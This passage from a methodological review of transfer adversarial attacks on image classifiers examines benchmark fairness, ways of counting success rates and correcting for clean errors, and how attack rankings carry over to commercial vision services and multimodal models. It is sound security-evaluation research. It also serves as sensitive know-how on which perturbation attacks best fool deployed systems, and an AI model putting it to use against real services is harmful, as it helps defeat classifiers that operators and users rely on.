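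A gain over I-FGSM is thus weak evidence that a method would help an attacker who already uses the standard tricks. However, Li and his co-authors chose the stronger base for its results without any added method, which may favour methods that work well with its particular alterations. They also used default settings for the tricks, because tuning every combination would have taken too much computation.

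### Rankings within and across categories

Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred attacks into categories, such as attacks that change the gradient update, transform the image, or modify the surrogate. They run the attacks in each category with the same budget and number of steps, and find that many later attacks fail to beat earlier ones. Of the 21 gradient-update attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in their benchmark, ten have a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM over all 13 models and defences, and 14 do worse than it on ViT. DEM transforms the image by averaging over several resized copies, and seven of the 15 image-transforming attacks listed after it have a lower average success rate.

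Wang and his co-authors take this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the original papers, and name AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM as examples. The criticism is not entirely fair, because both attacks appear to compute one gradient per step, while VMI-FGSM computes about 20. AdaMSI-FGM scores higher than MI-FGSM, which uses the same amount of computation, on both VGG-16 (64.6% to 57.9%) and ViT (15.1% to 14.5%). AI-FGTM scores lower than MI-FGSM on both models (52.9% and 13.2%), so the criticism of this attack holds even when computation is equal. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients, so its rankings partly reflect how much computation each attack uses.

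Comparing an attack only with attacks from other categories can also mislead. US-MM, which scales and mixes pictures, scores 90.1% on VGG-16 and 37.5% on ViT, while DEM, an earlier attack from the same category, scores 93.1% and 48.2%. A paper that compared US-MM only with gradient-update attacks such as VMI-FGSM, which scores 70.8% and 31.9%, could still present it as a clear advance.

The benchmark therefore recommends comparing a new attack mainly with others of its kind, then examining how well it combines with attacks of other kinds, and reporting how much computation it takes. An attacker would use the strongest combination, whatever the categories. When Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs made from 15 attacks, the pairs were generally stronger than the attacks they combined. The best pair, which reached 78.5%, joined an ensemble of surrogates with SIA, which applies different changes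 to different blocks of the image. Such combinations need testing because their gains do not simply add up, as TA-Bench found with Admix.

### Rankings on other victims

Even when attacks are compared with equal settings and equal computation, the results hold only for the victims tested. Yu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on 18 victims, including two unusual kinds. Spiking networks pass on signals as discrete pulses, and dynamic networks first process a small version of the picture and then, if their confidence is low, selected patches. The table gives some of the success rates, in percent, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. LinBP skips the network's nonlinear functions when it computes the gradient.

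| Victim | SGM | LinBP | IR | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 85.4 | 91.5 | 66.3 | 62.0 |
| Inception v3 | 42.5 | 55.6 | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 13.4 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Spiking VGG-16 | 73.8 | 84.3 | 60.3 | 68.6 |
| Dynamic ResNet-50 | 19.2 | 17.5 | 12.6 | 18.0 |

LinBP beats SGM on the convolutional networks but loses to it on ViT-B/16. IR beats MI-FGSM on the first three victims but loses on the last two. The reversal between LinBP and SGM matters more in practice, since transformers are far more common than spiking or dynamic networks. The figures for the unusual networks may include pictures the victim misclassified even without an attack, because Yu and his co-authors selected pictures that the seven surrogates classified correctly but did not require every victim to do so.

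They also counted how many adversarial examples fooled all 18 models. The best attack, DI with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, did so for 5.56% of the images, and the best attack from ResNet-50 did so for 1.22%. This standard is very demanding, because the result cannot exceed the success rate on the model that is hardest to fool, and an attacker usually faces one system, not 18. Still, the results show that an attack can score high on a few convolutional networks and rarely produce an image that fools all the models.

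Changing the defence produces even larger reversals in how attacks rank. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, DI scored 81.4% against NRP and 16.1% against DiffPure, while CDA, a generator attack, scored 3.9% against NRP and 62.0% against DiffPure. An author who included only one of these cleaning defences could make either attack look far superior, depending on which defence they chose.

In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) examined attacks that combine several surrogate models and then refine the adversarial image with a few queries to the victim model. They argue that earlier papers tested such attacks under overly favourable conditions. Their 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet vary how closely the surrogates match the victims and include robust victims. They also add a baseline missing from earlier evaluations, an attack that uses the same kind of surrogates but no queries.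 The existing methods did not stay effective in the harder settings, and the queries helped little or not at all.

This seems to conflict with the results of Zheng and colleagues, who found that the best score-based query attacks, including BASES, also use surrogates. But the two studies used different baselines. Zheng and colleagues showed that surrogates help by comparing these attacks with query attacks that have no surrogate, while Brau and colleagues tested whether queries help by comparing them with surrogate attacks that make no queries. The *RobustBlack* results for BASES are consistent with both studies, since doubling its queries changed almost nothing, while robust surrogates helped it a great deal against robust victims.

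### Tuning on the reported victims

Nearly every attack has its own settings, such as the strength of a blur, the number of patches to drop or the layer whose features it disturbs. If researchers choose these settings by looking at success rates on the victim models in their final table, the attack benefits from information that a real transfer attacker does not have.

The measured success rate of a setting h on a set of victims V has three parts:

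measured(h, V) = general(h) + specific(h, V) + noise

The measured success rate of an attack setting combines its average rate on victim models of this kind, its deviation from that average on the particular victims tested, and noise from the limited number of images. Choosing the setting with the highest measured rate favours settings for which all three are high, so the reported rate tends to exceed what the attack would achieve on a new victim.

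Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, each with a true success rate of 50%. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of each measurement is √(0.5 · 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest measured rate would on average be about three points too high. In practice the settings are usually tested on the same pictures, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. More pictures reduce this noise, but only tests on new victim models can show how much of a setting's advantage is specific to the models used to choose it.

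The stronger blur in *TESSER* raised scores by as much as 14.5 points on the old Inception networks but lowered them by two points on other transformers, which shows that much of a setting's benefit can be specific to certain target models. A researcher who saw these results before choosing the blur could gain more from that choice than many new attacks gain from their central idea.

As elsewhere in machine learning, the remedy is to tune on one set and report on another. Li and colleagues tuned each attack on 500 separate images, using their ten main models as victims, and then attacked 15 models not used in tuning. Most conclusions held, but the top-ranked attack changed. On the main models, the self-ensemble attack from DeiT-B led LinBP from ConvNeXt-B by 0.2 points, which is too small a lead to count as a win. On the 15 new victims, LinBP came first.

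The held-out models need to differ in architecture and training from the models used to tune the attack. If a researcher tunes an attack on ResNet-50 and reports results on ResNet-101, much of what was fitted to ResNet-50 will also work on ResNet-101. To support a claim about robust systems, the held-out set should include adversarially trained networks from research groups other than those that trained the tuning models.

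A public set of held-out victim models becomes a weaker test over time, because later authors see the published results and design their attacks with those models in mind. This problem has affected the four Inception networks from 2016 and 2017 for years. The NIPS 2017 contest reduced it by using secret images and defences that the attackers could not query.

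## How successes are counted and averaged

Two papers can run the same attack on the same network with the same settings and report very different success rates because they count successes differently. The counting method matters most for robust networks, which misclassify many pictures without any attack.

### Four ways to count a success

The simplest measure is the raw success rate, the share of all adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. Wang and colleagues use this measure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses it too, but also reports clean accuracy so readers can see how often the victim was wrong before the attack.

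Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the victim model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. They wanted a measure that depends less on clean accuracy, which differs between models. If a model makes no errors on clean inputs, their rate equals the raw rate.

Other papers count only pictures that the victim first classifies correctly. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) selects these pictures separately for each victim, to distinguish failures caused by the attack from existing errors. Li and colleagues use one set of pictures that all their victims classify correctly. They report the victims' accuracy under attack, because a success rate of this kind would require selecting pictures again whenever someone added a victim. A drawback of the shared set is that pictures ten different models all classify correctly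 are probably easier than average and harder to push across a boundary between labels.

Finally, Fenaux and colleagues subtract the clean error from the error under attack and report the difference as added error.

Suppose a victim classifies 70 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attack has these effects:

| Before the attack | After the attack | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 |
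| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same label | 21 |

The four counts then give four results:

| What counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every misclassified adversarial image | (14 + 6 + 21) / 100 | 41% |
| Any changed prediction | (14 + 3 + 6) / 100 | 23% |
| Errors on pictures first classified correctly | 14 / 70 | 20% |
| Added error | 41 − 30 | 11 points |

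An attack that did nothing would score 30% on the first count and zero on the other three.

### Removing the clean errors

Readers can partly convert one count into another. Let c be the clean error, s the success rate on pictures that the victim first classifies correctly, and r the share of clean errors that the attack happens to repair. The victim's errors under attack are the clean errors that remain plus the new ones:

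raw ASR = c(1 − r) + s(1 − c) = c + s(1 − c) − rc

Solving for s gives:

s = (raw ASR − c + rc) / (1 − c)

Papers almost never report r, but it cannot be negative, so:

s ≥ (raw ASR − c) / (1 − c)

In the example, c is 30%, s is 20% and r is 10%. The bound gives 11/70, or 15.7%, a little below the true 20%.

Fenaux and colleagues' results for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet show how much the conversion can change. The figures are percentages, except added error, which is in percentage points.

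| Victim | Surrogate | Clean error | Raw ASR | Added error | s is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Standard | 28.34 | 30.01 | 1.67 | 2.3 |
| Robust | Robust | 28.34 | 36.41 | 8.07 | 11.3 |
| Standard | Standard | 24.22 | 58.16 | 33.94 | 44.8 |
| Standard | Robust | 24.22 | 34.84 | 10.62 | 14.0 |

Switching to a robust surrogate raises the raw success rate against robust victims by about a fifth, but it raises the lower bound on s almost fivefold. These figures are averages over many victims, so the bound applies to a weighted average of s, with slightly more weight on the more accurate victims.

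Attacks do sometimes repair errors. With the median robust surrogate, the BIA attack lowered the error of robust ImageNet models from 28.34% to 28.14%, so it repaired more errors than it caused. A strong untargeted attack should seldom repair errors, because it pushes images away from their true labels. But even a few repairs matter when the attack is weak. If VNI-FGSM from a standard surrogate repaired 5% of the clean errors, its true s on robust victims would be 4.3%, nearly twice the lower bound.

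When every changed prediction counts as a success, the reported rate sets an upper limit on s, the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack fools. The rate is s(1 − c) + wc, where c is the clean error and w is the share of clean errors whose label changes, so s is at most the rate divided by 1 − c. In the *RobustBlack* experiments, the robust ResNet-50 has a clean error of 35.98%, and MI-FGSM has a reported rate of 1.53% at a budget of 4/255. MI-FGSM therefore fooled the network on at most 2.4% of the correctly classified pictures.

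Djilani and colleagues may not always have followed their own formula. Their 43.84% rate for AutoAttack on this network is close to RobustBench's result for correctly classified pictures. The formula would give only about 29% if AutoAttack did not alter the pictures the network already had wrong, so the experiment probably excluded them.

### Rates that also depend on the surrogate or on a white-box attack

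*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a stricter condition, counting an image only if both the surrogate and the victim classify the original correctly and the attack then fools the surrogate. The success rate is the share of these images whose adversarial versions also fool the victim. This removes the effects of both models' accuracy and of the attack's strength on the surrogate, so it suits research into why adversarial examples transfer.

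A transfer rate counted only over the pictures that fool the surrogate is a poor measure of danger. An attack that fools the surrogate on 10% of pictures, and the victim on 80% of those, has a transfer rate of 80% but fools both models on only 8% of all pictures. The 2016 comparison of FGSM and I-FGSM on two copies of Inception v3 used this kind of rate, so the reported 56% and 46% do not show which attack fooled the second copy more often overall.

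*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also divides the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same victim. The ratio helps show whether a transfer attack failed because the victim has few adversarial examples or because the attack missed them. But dividing raw rates does not remove the clean errors. If a victim misclassifies 38% of clean pictures and a white-box attack fools it on every picture, an attack that changes nothing gets a ratio of 0.38. The ratio should use success rates on pictures whose clean versions the victim classifies correctly.

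### The robust column of Wang and colleagues

The clean-error problem is severe for the adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Nearly all untargeted attacks on this network score between 39% and 51%, and the benchmark's tables have no column for unaltered pictures.

The network comes from *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which showed how to make one-step adversarial training resist multi-step attacks with little extra computation. The method starts each FGSM step from a random point in the box instead of from the original picture. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a network trained without the random start had 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, and one trained with it had 44.01%. Their ImageNet network had 43% accuracy under PGD at 2/255. Wang and colleagues cite this method but do not state the training budget of the network they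 attacked.

The scores give a good idea of the clean error, c. If an attack repairs no more errors than it causes, its raw rate cannot be lower than c, so the lowest score in a column is an approximate ceiling on c. On the adversarially trained network, the lowest score is 38.4%, from a generator attack called ADA, and several other weak attacks score between 39% and 40%. VMI-FGSM fools ViT more than four times as often as I-FGSM does (31.9% and 7.5%), but it scores only 2.2 points higher on the adversarially trained network. This small difference makes sense if the network already misclassified most of the counted images before the attack.

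Other robust networks have similar clean errors. The robust ResNet-50 in RobustBench misclassifies 36% of clean ImageNet pictures, and one that Awad and colleagues trained misclassifies about 39%. The benchmark uses neither of these networks, and its 1,000 pictures may be easier than those in the usual test set, so a clean error of 36% to 38.4% is only a reasonable guess. The table shows the smallest s, in percent, for each end of this range.

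| Attack | Raw ASR | s if c = 36% | s if c = 38.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| LGV | 44.6 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| L2T | 48.6 | 19.7 | 16.6 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 54.4 | 52.6 |

L2T searches for the best combination of picture changes at each step. It is only about 1.2 times as successful as MI-FGSM by raw rates, but roughly three to five times as successful by these estimates. The column therefore contains more information about the attacks than it seems to, because a large constant in every rate obscures the differences between them.

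The correction also explains why I-FGSM seemed to do better against this network than against the undefended VGG-16, since only a few percentage points of its success rate here come from the attack. LGV's rate falls to between 10% and 13%, close to its 15.16% on the robust ResNet-50 in the *RobustBlack* tests.

Most of these attacks have little effect on the network for a budget of 16/255. If the network is the ImageNet model that Wong and colleagues describe, a white-box attack with an eighth of that budget (2/255) raises its error to 57%. Only two of the benchmark's untargeted transfer attacks, OPS and DRA, exceed 57%.

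Other columns need the correction to different degrees. The lowest score is 1.4% against HGD and 8.4% against DiffPure, so clean errors can explain little of a high score against either defence. The lowest score against randomised smoothing is 26.2%, so MI-FGSM's 27.4% is probably almost all clean error.

### Targeted success as a check

A model's errors on unmodified images rarely match the target label of a targeted attack. If the model misclassifies 38% of the images, its errors are spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, and the target is a random wrong label, an attack that leaves the images unchanged succeeds about 0.04% of the time.

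The chance level is higher when the true and target labels are easy to confuse. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which studies attacks on training data, measured how often an image classifier trained on correct labels made the mistake the attacker wanted. The classifier mistook trucks for deer in 0.1% of cases and dogs for cats in 6.1%. A targeted test with hand-picked pairs of labels therefore still needs a clean baseline.

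In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, L2T scores 48.6% on the adversarially trained network as an untargeted attack and 0.2% (two pictures out of 1,000) as a targeted one. The targeted version ran for 300 steps instead of ten and scored 80.5% on VGG-16 and 86.8% on HGD, so it worked well against other victims. The gap between the two scores on the robust network supports the view that the untargeted scores greatly overstate the attacker's power over it. The gap does not show that L2T's untargeted success comes entirely from pictures the network misclassifies without an attack, because pushing a picture to any of 999 wrong labels is much easier than pushing it to a chosen one.

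A low targeted success rate on a hardened network is evidence for its defence only if the same attack does well on standard networks. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that the best targeted attack fooled its ViT surrogate 85.51% of the time, but no targeted attack exceeded 1.41% on any of five standard networks or 1.15% on any of three hardened ones. The low rates on the hardened networks therefore can't be credited to the defences, because the attacks did not transfer to the standard networks either. Targeted transfer was already difficult in the NIPS 2017 contest. Kurakin and colleagues include the account of a team whose untargeted attack fooled many undefended public networks about 90% of the time or more, while its targeted attack transferred badly.

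As a targeted attack, OPS scores 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, where no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeds 0.3%. It also scores 70.0% against HGD, 48.8% against NRP, 39.1% against DiffPure and 36.3% against randomised smoothing. Its scores on the seven standard victims are lower than on any of the five defences, ranging from 13.0% to 34.3%.

A scoring error would explain the results more simply than OPS having found large, meaningful patterns of the target class. Robust networks respond to such patterns, but so do standard networks, so the patterns would not readily explain why the attack succeeded on VGG-16 only 19.7% of the time. Counting any wrong label as a success on the defences, but only the target label on the standard networks, would produce these results. All five figures for the defences look like ordinary untargeted results and are above the lowest untargeted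 scores on the same defences.

Rerunning the attack would settle the matter, but the published figures are not enough to do so. Wang and colleagues conclude that all the targeted attacks have limited effect on defences, but the OPS row as printed does not fit that conclusion. Until someone checks the 45.2% figure, it is weak evidence that targeted attacks can beat adversarial training.

### What an average hides

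The last column of the benchmark's tables averages success rates over all 13 models, including the surrogate. MI-FGSM's average is 38.3%, which includes a 99.9% success rate on the surrogate. Without the surrogate, the average falls to 33.1%.

Including the surrogate in the average also changes comparisons between attacks. FGSM leads I-FGSM by 2.6 points in the published averages (30.3% to 27.7%), but by 7.0 points over the 12 victims other than the surrogate (28.7% to 21.7%). The published gap is smaller because it includes I-FGSM's near-perfect white-box score, which offsets much of its poor transfer.

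The distortion is larger for attacks that use several surrogates. In the benchmark's test of such attacks, four of the 13 models are surrogates. A plain combination of the four has an average success rate of 66.8% when they are counted and 52.2% when they are excluded. Excluding the surrogates can also change which attack ranks higher. CWA, which looks for weaknesses that the surrogates share, beats LGV by 59.7% to 58.8% in the published averages, but LGV leads by 44.4% to 43.2% on the other nine models.

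The average also includes clean errors, which are images a model misclassifies without any attack. If the adversarially trained network and randomised smoothing have clean error rates near the lowest attack success rates recorded against them, these two victims together add about five points to every attack's average over the 12 victims, even if the attack does nothing.

The overall average also depends on the mix of victims. MI-FGSM averages 49.6% on the three convolutional victims, 22.8% on the four transformers and 31.5% on the five defences. Adding two more old convolutional networks to the table would raise the overall average without improving the attack.

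A high mean can also hide a low success rate on a particular victim. The generator attack LTP averages 73.0% over the 12 victims and PGN averages 68.2%, but LTP fools DiffPure only 26.0% of the time, while PGN's lowest score on any victim is 42.3%. LTP is better for an attacker who wants the highest average success over these victims, and PGN is better for one who needs a fair chance against any of them. PGN's 42.3% is for randomised smoothing, so the lowest score also needs to be corrected for the victim's errors on clean images.

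Li and colleagues also average over surrogates, because all ten of their models serve as both surrogates and victims. For each surrogate, they average accuracy over the victims, then report the mean, best and worst of these averages across surrogates. The spread shows how much an attacker gains from choosing a good surrogate.

For a defender, the strongest attack matters more than the average one. Sitawarin and colleagues (2024), in *PubDef*, tested defences with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet, their defence kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. An average over all the attacks would have made their defence look safer. They also report its clean accuracy, 78%, so readers can calculate that the strongest attack fooled the defended network on at least 16/78, or about 21%, of the pictures it had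 classified correctly.

The success rate of the strongest single attack can understate the risk if an attacker can send several versions of a picture. Two attacks that each succeed on 40% of the pictures may together succeed on anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how much their successes overlap. A table of transfer attacks could therefore include a combined figure that counts a picture if any of the attacks succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does for its four attacks.

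### Sampling error, paired comparisons and repeated runs

For a rate p measured on n pictures, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 45%, a 95% interval extends about 3.1 points in each direction with 1,000 pictures and about 1.4 points with 5,000. Many papers report such rates to a tenth of a point.

Overlapping intervals do not always mean that two attacks are equally good. Researchers usually run both attacks on the same pictures, and pictures on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of pictures on which only the first attack succeeds, and d the number on which only the second does. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses:

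z = (b − d) / √(b + d)

A z value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. On the adversarially trained network, MI-FGSM succeeds on nine more pictures than I-FGSM, 406 to 397. If MI-FGSM alone succeeds on nine pictures and I-FGSM alone on none, z is 3.0 and the difference is convincing. If those counts are 20 and 11, z is 1.6 and the difference could easily be chance. Both cases produce the same published rates, so a reader cannot run the test unless the paper gives b and d. With counts this small, an exact version of the test is safer than the formula.

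All 12 victims are tested on the same 1,000 pictures, so their average is less precise than one based on 12,000 separate pictures. MI-FGSM's rates on the 12 victims have a standard deviation of about 16 points, ten times the sampling error of a typical single rate. Estimating how well the attack would do on new models therefore requires testing more victims, even if each rate already has a narrow confidence interval from the number of pictures used.

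Results also vary because of randomness. Many attacks alter the picture at random, and a generator or fine-tuned surrogate depends on the random numbers used in its training. Some defences, such as randomised smoothing and DiffPure, are random too. Wang and colleagues' tables give one figure for each attack and victim, with no spread over repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much of a small lead is due to chance.

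Repeating the test with different random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs. If an attack trains a model first, each run should repeat the training, since that may be the largest source of variation. Averaging ten runs on the same 1,000 pictures reduces the error from the attack's randomness but not the error from the choice of pictures, which requires more pictures to reduce.

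### What a table should report

A table of attack results needs only a few more figures than most papers now give:

- the clean error of every victim, measured on the same pictures with the same preprocessing;
- the success rate on the pictures that the victim first classified correctly, and the number of those pictures;
- the white-box success rate on the surrogate, in a separate column that does not enter the average;
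- the lowest success rate on any victim, next to the mean;
- a 95% interval and the spread over repeated runs, with b and d for any close comparison.

Authors could also publish a file listing each picture's true label and the victim's answers before and after the attack. Readers could then calculate the success rate under any of the definitions and run the paired tests themselves.

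## From benchmark models to deployed systems

The usual test helps the attacker in some ways, because the surrogate and the victim are both trained on ImageNet with the same 1,000 labels, and the image goes straight to the classifier. It also restricts the attacker, who gets one try per image, cannot choose the image, and may not change any colour value by more than ε. Someone attacking a live service can try again, look for an easier image, or alter the image more heavily if no person will check it.

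The benchmark success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the rate against a real system. Suppose an attack fools a classifier 80% of the time, but the picture must also get past two other checks, each of which it passes half the time. If these outcomes are independent, the attack succeeds 0.8 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 20% of the time. But an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

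### What the attacker knows

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose parameters the attacker cannot see. They classify the attacks along four dimensions:

- whether the attacker can query the victim before sending the final picture;
- what the victim returns, which may be a single label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all labels;
- the quality of the data the attacker starts with;
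- the quantity of that data.

Suya and colleagues treat the availability of pretrained models as a separate question. The usual transfer test combines no query access to the victim model with nearly ideal training data. They call the lack of query access the most challenging setting. Their example is a malware writer who cannot test the malware on the victim's scanner. Yet in the usual test, the attacker's surrogate is trained on the victim's own training set. Few real attackers are likely to have a company's training data but be unable to send an image to its public service.

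An attacker on a commercial vision service probably doesn't know the training data, but can pay to send pictures and get back several labels with scores. Suya and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to attacks that use these top few scores. They adapted existing methods and beat the earlier results, but still did worse than attacks that use only the top label. Since the scores contain more information than the label alone, better attacks of this kind probably remain to be found.

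### Four commercial vision services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran the first large, systematic test of transfer attacks on commercial services. They sent altered pictures to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. For object recognition they used 20 pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes. For gender recognition they used 200 photographs of faces and left out Google, which did not offer it.

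Mao and colleagues combined nine attacks with surrogates that differed in architecture, depth, pretraining and training data. This gave 180 settings, each with 200 pictures, for a total of 36,000 adversarial examples. The surrogates for object recognition were trained on only about 500 pictures per class, although some had been pretrained on all of ImageNet. Mao and colleagues describe their perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255) as a stress test because some noise is already visible.

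Scoring the answers was harder than in a benchmark. Rekognition labelled a picture of a baseball as "Sports" with a score of 91.7%, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three labels are reasonable, but a test that scores only the top label would count "Sports" as an error. The services also use far more labels than the surrogate, and each has its own set.

Mao and colleagues dealt with the mismatched labels by hand. For each class c and each service, they went through the answers to the unaltered pictures and listed the acceptable labels, M(c). To deal with multiple answers, they ignored labels with a score below a threshold σ, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose scores tend to be lower. A response then matches a class if:

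the service returns at least one label in M(c) with a score above σ

The misclassification rate is the share of altered pictures for which the service's response no longer matches the true class. The matching rate is the share for which the response matches the surrogate's wrong class. A service can return both right and wrong labels, so a picture can count towards the matching rate without being misclassified. If the list M(c) is too broad, the misclassification rate comes out too low and the matching rate too high.

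The table gives object recognition results in percent. The first two columns are averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates, and the last column is for random noise.

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate | Misclassification rate, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

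On average, the services misclassified 14% of the attacked pictures. Even this figure may overstate the attacks' effect, because it includes pictures that the services would have misclassified without an attack. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the services in general. Alibaba, for example, has the lowest misclassification rate but almost the highest matching rate.

In an experiment on perturbation size, Mao and colleagues moved every colour value up or down by the full 0.1 at random, drawing new noise until the picture fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. This used no gradients, yet it did between 1.7 and 4 times as well as the average attack, partly because three of the nine attacks look for very small perturbations, which transfer badly. But by the paper's regression estimates, noise also beat FGSM from a ResNet on all four services. FGSM from VGG-16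 beat noise by roughly 5 to 12 points. At a large budget, much of an attack's success can thus come from the size of the perturbation alone, so a table of transfer results would be easier to interpret with a row for random noise of the same size.

Mao and colleagues also checked whether six findings from laboratory tests held on the services.

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
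| One-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones, and attacks that minimise the perturbation transfer worst | Held |
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily, and targeted ones almost never do | Held in part, since the matching rates were low but clearly above zero |
| A larger limit on each colour value greatly improves transfer | Held in part, since the overall Euclidean size mattered far more |
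| Simpler surrogates are better | Failed, since a medium depth could beat both shallower and deeper networks |
| Attacks from VGG networks transfer to all victims, and others rarely leave their own family | Failed, since no architecture was best overall |
| Attacks transfer better if the surrogate's score for the wrong label is far ahead of the next | Failed for raw scores, but held for probabilities |

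For Mao's attacks, the correlation between a perturbation's Euclidean size and misclassification was above 0.8, while Yu and colleagues found little correlation in their benchmark. The two results are compatible because Mao's attacks ranged from tiny perturbations to ones that used the whole perturbation budget, whereas the attacks in a typical benchmark all use much of it.

The choice of service explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the choice of attack another 24%. The surrogate's pretraining and training data together added about one percentage point. Adversarial training of the surrogate, which made a large difference against robust victims in *RobustBlack*, hardly mattered here. However, Mao and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training that produces little robustness.

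Images that the surrogate model misclassified before the attack made better adversarial examples than the others. Benchmarks often exclude such images, but a real attacker would look for them.

The study includes no attacks on robust models or transformers, so it cannot show whether success on them predicts success on a service. It also predates the wide use of many current attacks and does not include MI-FGSM. Its advice to test a service with FGSM first is out of date, because several later iterated attacks transfer much better.

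### Unknown preprocessing

A live service may resize, crop or compress a picture before classifying it, and the attacker usually does not know how. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence of how much this matters. The researchers placed common operations in front of nine benchmark models and attacked them with pictures made on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255. The table gives average success rates in percent for MI-FGSM and for their own attack, GGS, which averages gradients at points around the picture and uses each gradient to choose the next point.

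| Operation before classification | MI-FGSM | GGS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 82.1 |
| Random resizing and padding | 37.8 | 82.2 |
| Fewer colour levels | 36.2 | 81.3 |
| JPEG compression | 33.5 | 79.0 |
| DiffPure | 19.2 | 42.1 |

Ordinary processing reduced the attacks' success by about three points at most, while DiffPure, a defence built to remove perturbations, roughly halved it. An attacker who does not know how a service resizes or compresses pictures may therefore lose little at this budget. The loss could well be greater at 4/255, and a real service may apply several operations in a row, which this experiment did not test.

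### Whether benchmarks rank attacks correctly

Defenders of the usual test can reply that it only needs to rank attacks in the order that holds for deployed systems, even if its success rates are wrong. If the ranking holds, researchers can still use it to choose which attack to study, and operators can use it to choose which one to test against.

Niu and colleagues ran the same nine attacks on benchmark models and commercial systems, so their experiments can test this reply. All nine attacks use gradients and differ mainly in how they collect them. The benchmark models included the three ensemble-trained Inception networks from 2017 and PiT-B, a standard transformer. The commercial systems were the image-labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and five multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. Two of the multimodal models were from OpenAI, two from Google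 and one from Anthropic.

For the commercial systems, Niu and colleagues report only accuracy before and after the attack. The multimodal models averaged 79.2% on clean pictures and the labelling services 60.3%. Correcting the accuracies for errors on clean pictures, as before, gives a lower bound on the share of correct answers that each attack overturned.

The table uses this lower bound for the two commercial columns and ordinary success rates for the others, all in percent. The surrogates for the benchmark and the multimodal models were a ResNet-50, an Inception v3 and a ViT-B, used together. The paper does not name the surrogates for the labelling services.

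| Attack | Ensemble-trained Inceptions | PiT-B | Labelling services | Multimodal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 42.7 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 5.6 |
| NI-FGSM | 46.9 | 51.9 | 40.7 | 6.2 |
| GI-FGSM | 55.3 | 64.8 | 40.9 | 8.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 62.2 | 66.8 | 46.6 | 11.6 |
| RAP | 61.7 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 17.2 |
| ANDA | 78.5 | 87.2 | 59.6 | 21.3 |
| GRA | 84.2 | 83.0 | 62.0 | 26.1 |
| PGN | 84.4 | 82.5 | 63.5 | 28.3 |
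| GGS | 91.5 | 94.6 | 74.2 | 40.0 |

The attacks rank in nearly the same order in every column. The rank correlation with the multimodal models is 0.98 for the Inception networks and 0.93 for PiT-B. With the labelling services, it is 0.87 and 0.83. Most of the disagreement with the services comes from MI-FGSM, which was the second strongest attack against Huawei but the weakest elsewhere. Without Huawei, the services' correlation with the Inception networks rises to 0.97.

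No single correction factor would turn an attack's benchmark success rate into a rate for commercial systems. MI-FGSM fools the Inception networks 43% of the time and overturns at least 48% of the labelling services' correct answers, but the lower bound for the multimodal models is only about 6%.

The ranking's agreement with results on the multimodal models also depends little on choosing victim models that are hard to attack. Niu and colleagues tested an Inception ResNet v2 with standard training, and the ranking of the nine attacks on it has a correlation of 0.98 with results on the multimodal models, the same as for the ensemble-trained networks. Hard victims spread the strongest attacks further apart, which makes the ranking less sensitive to chance. But an attack that is generally better seems to do better on all of these models, with or without adversarial training.

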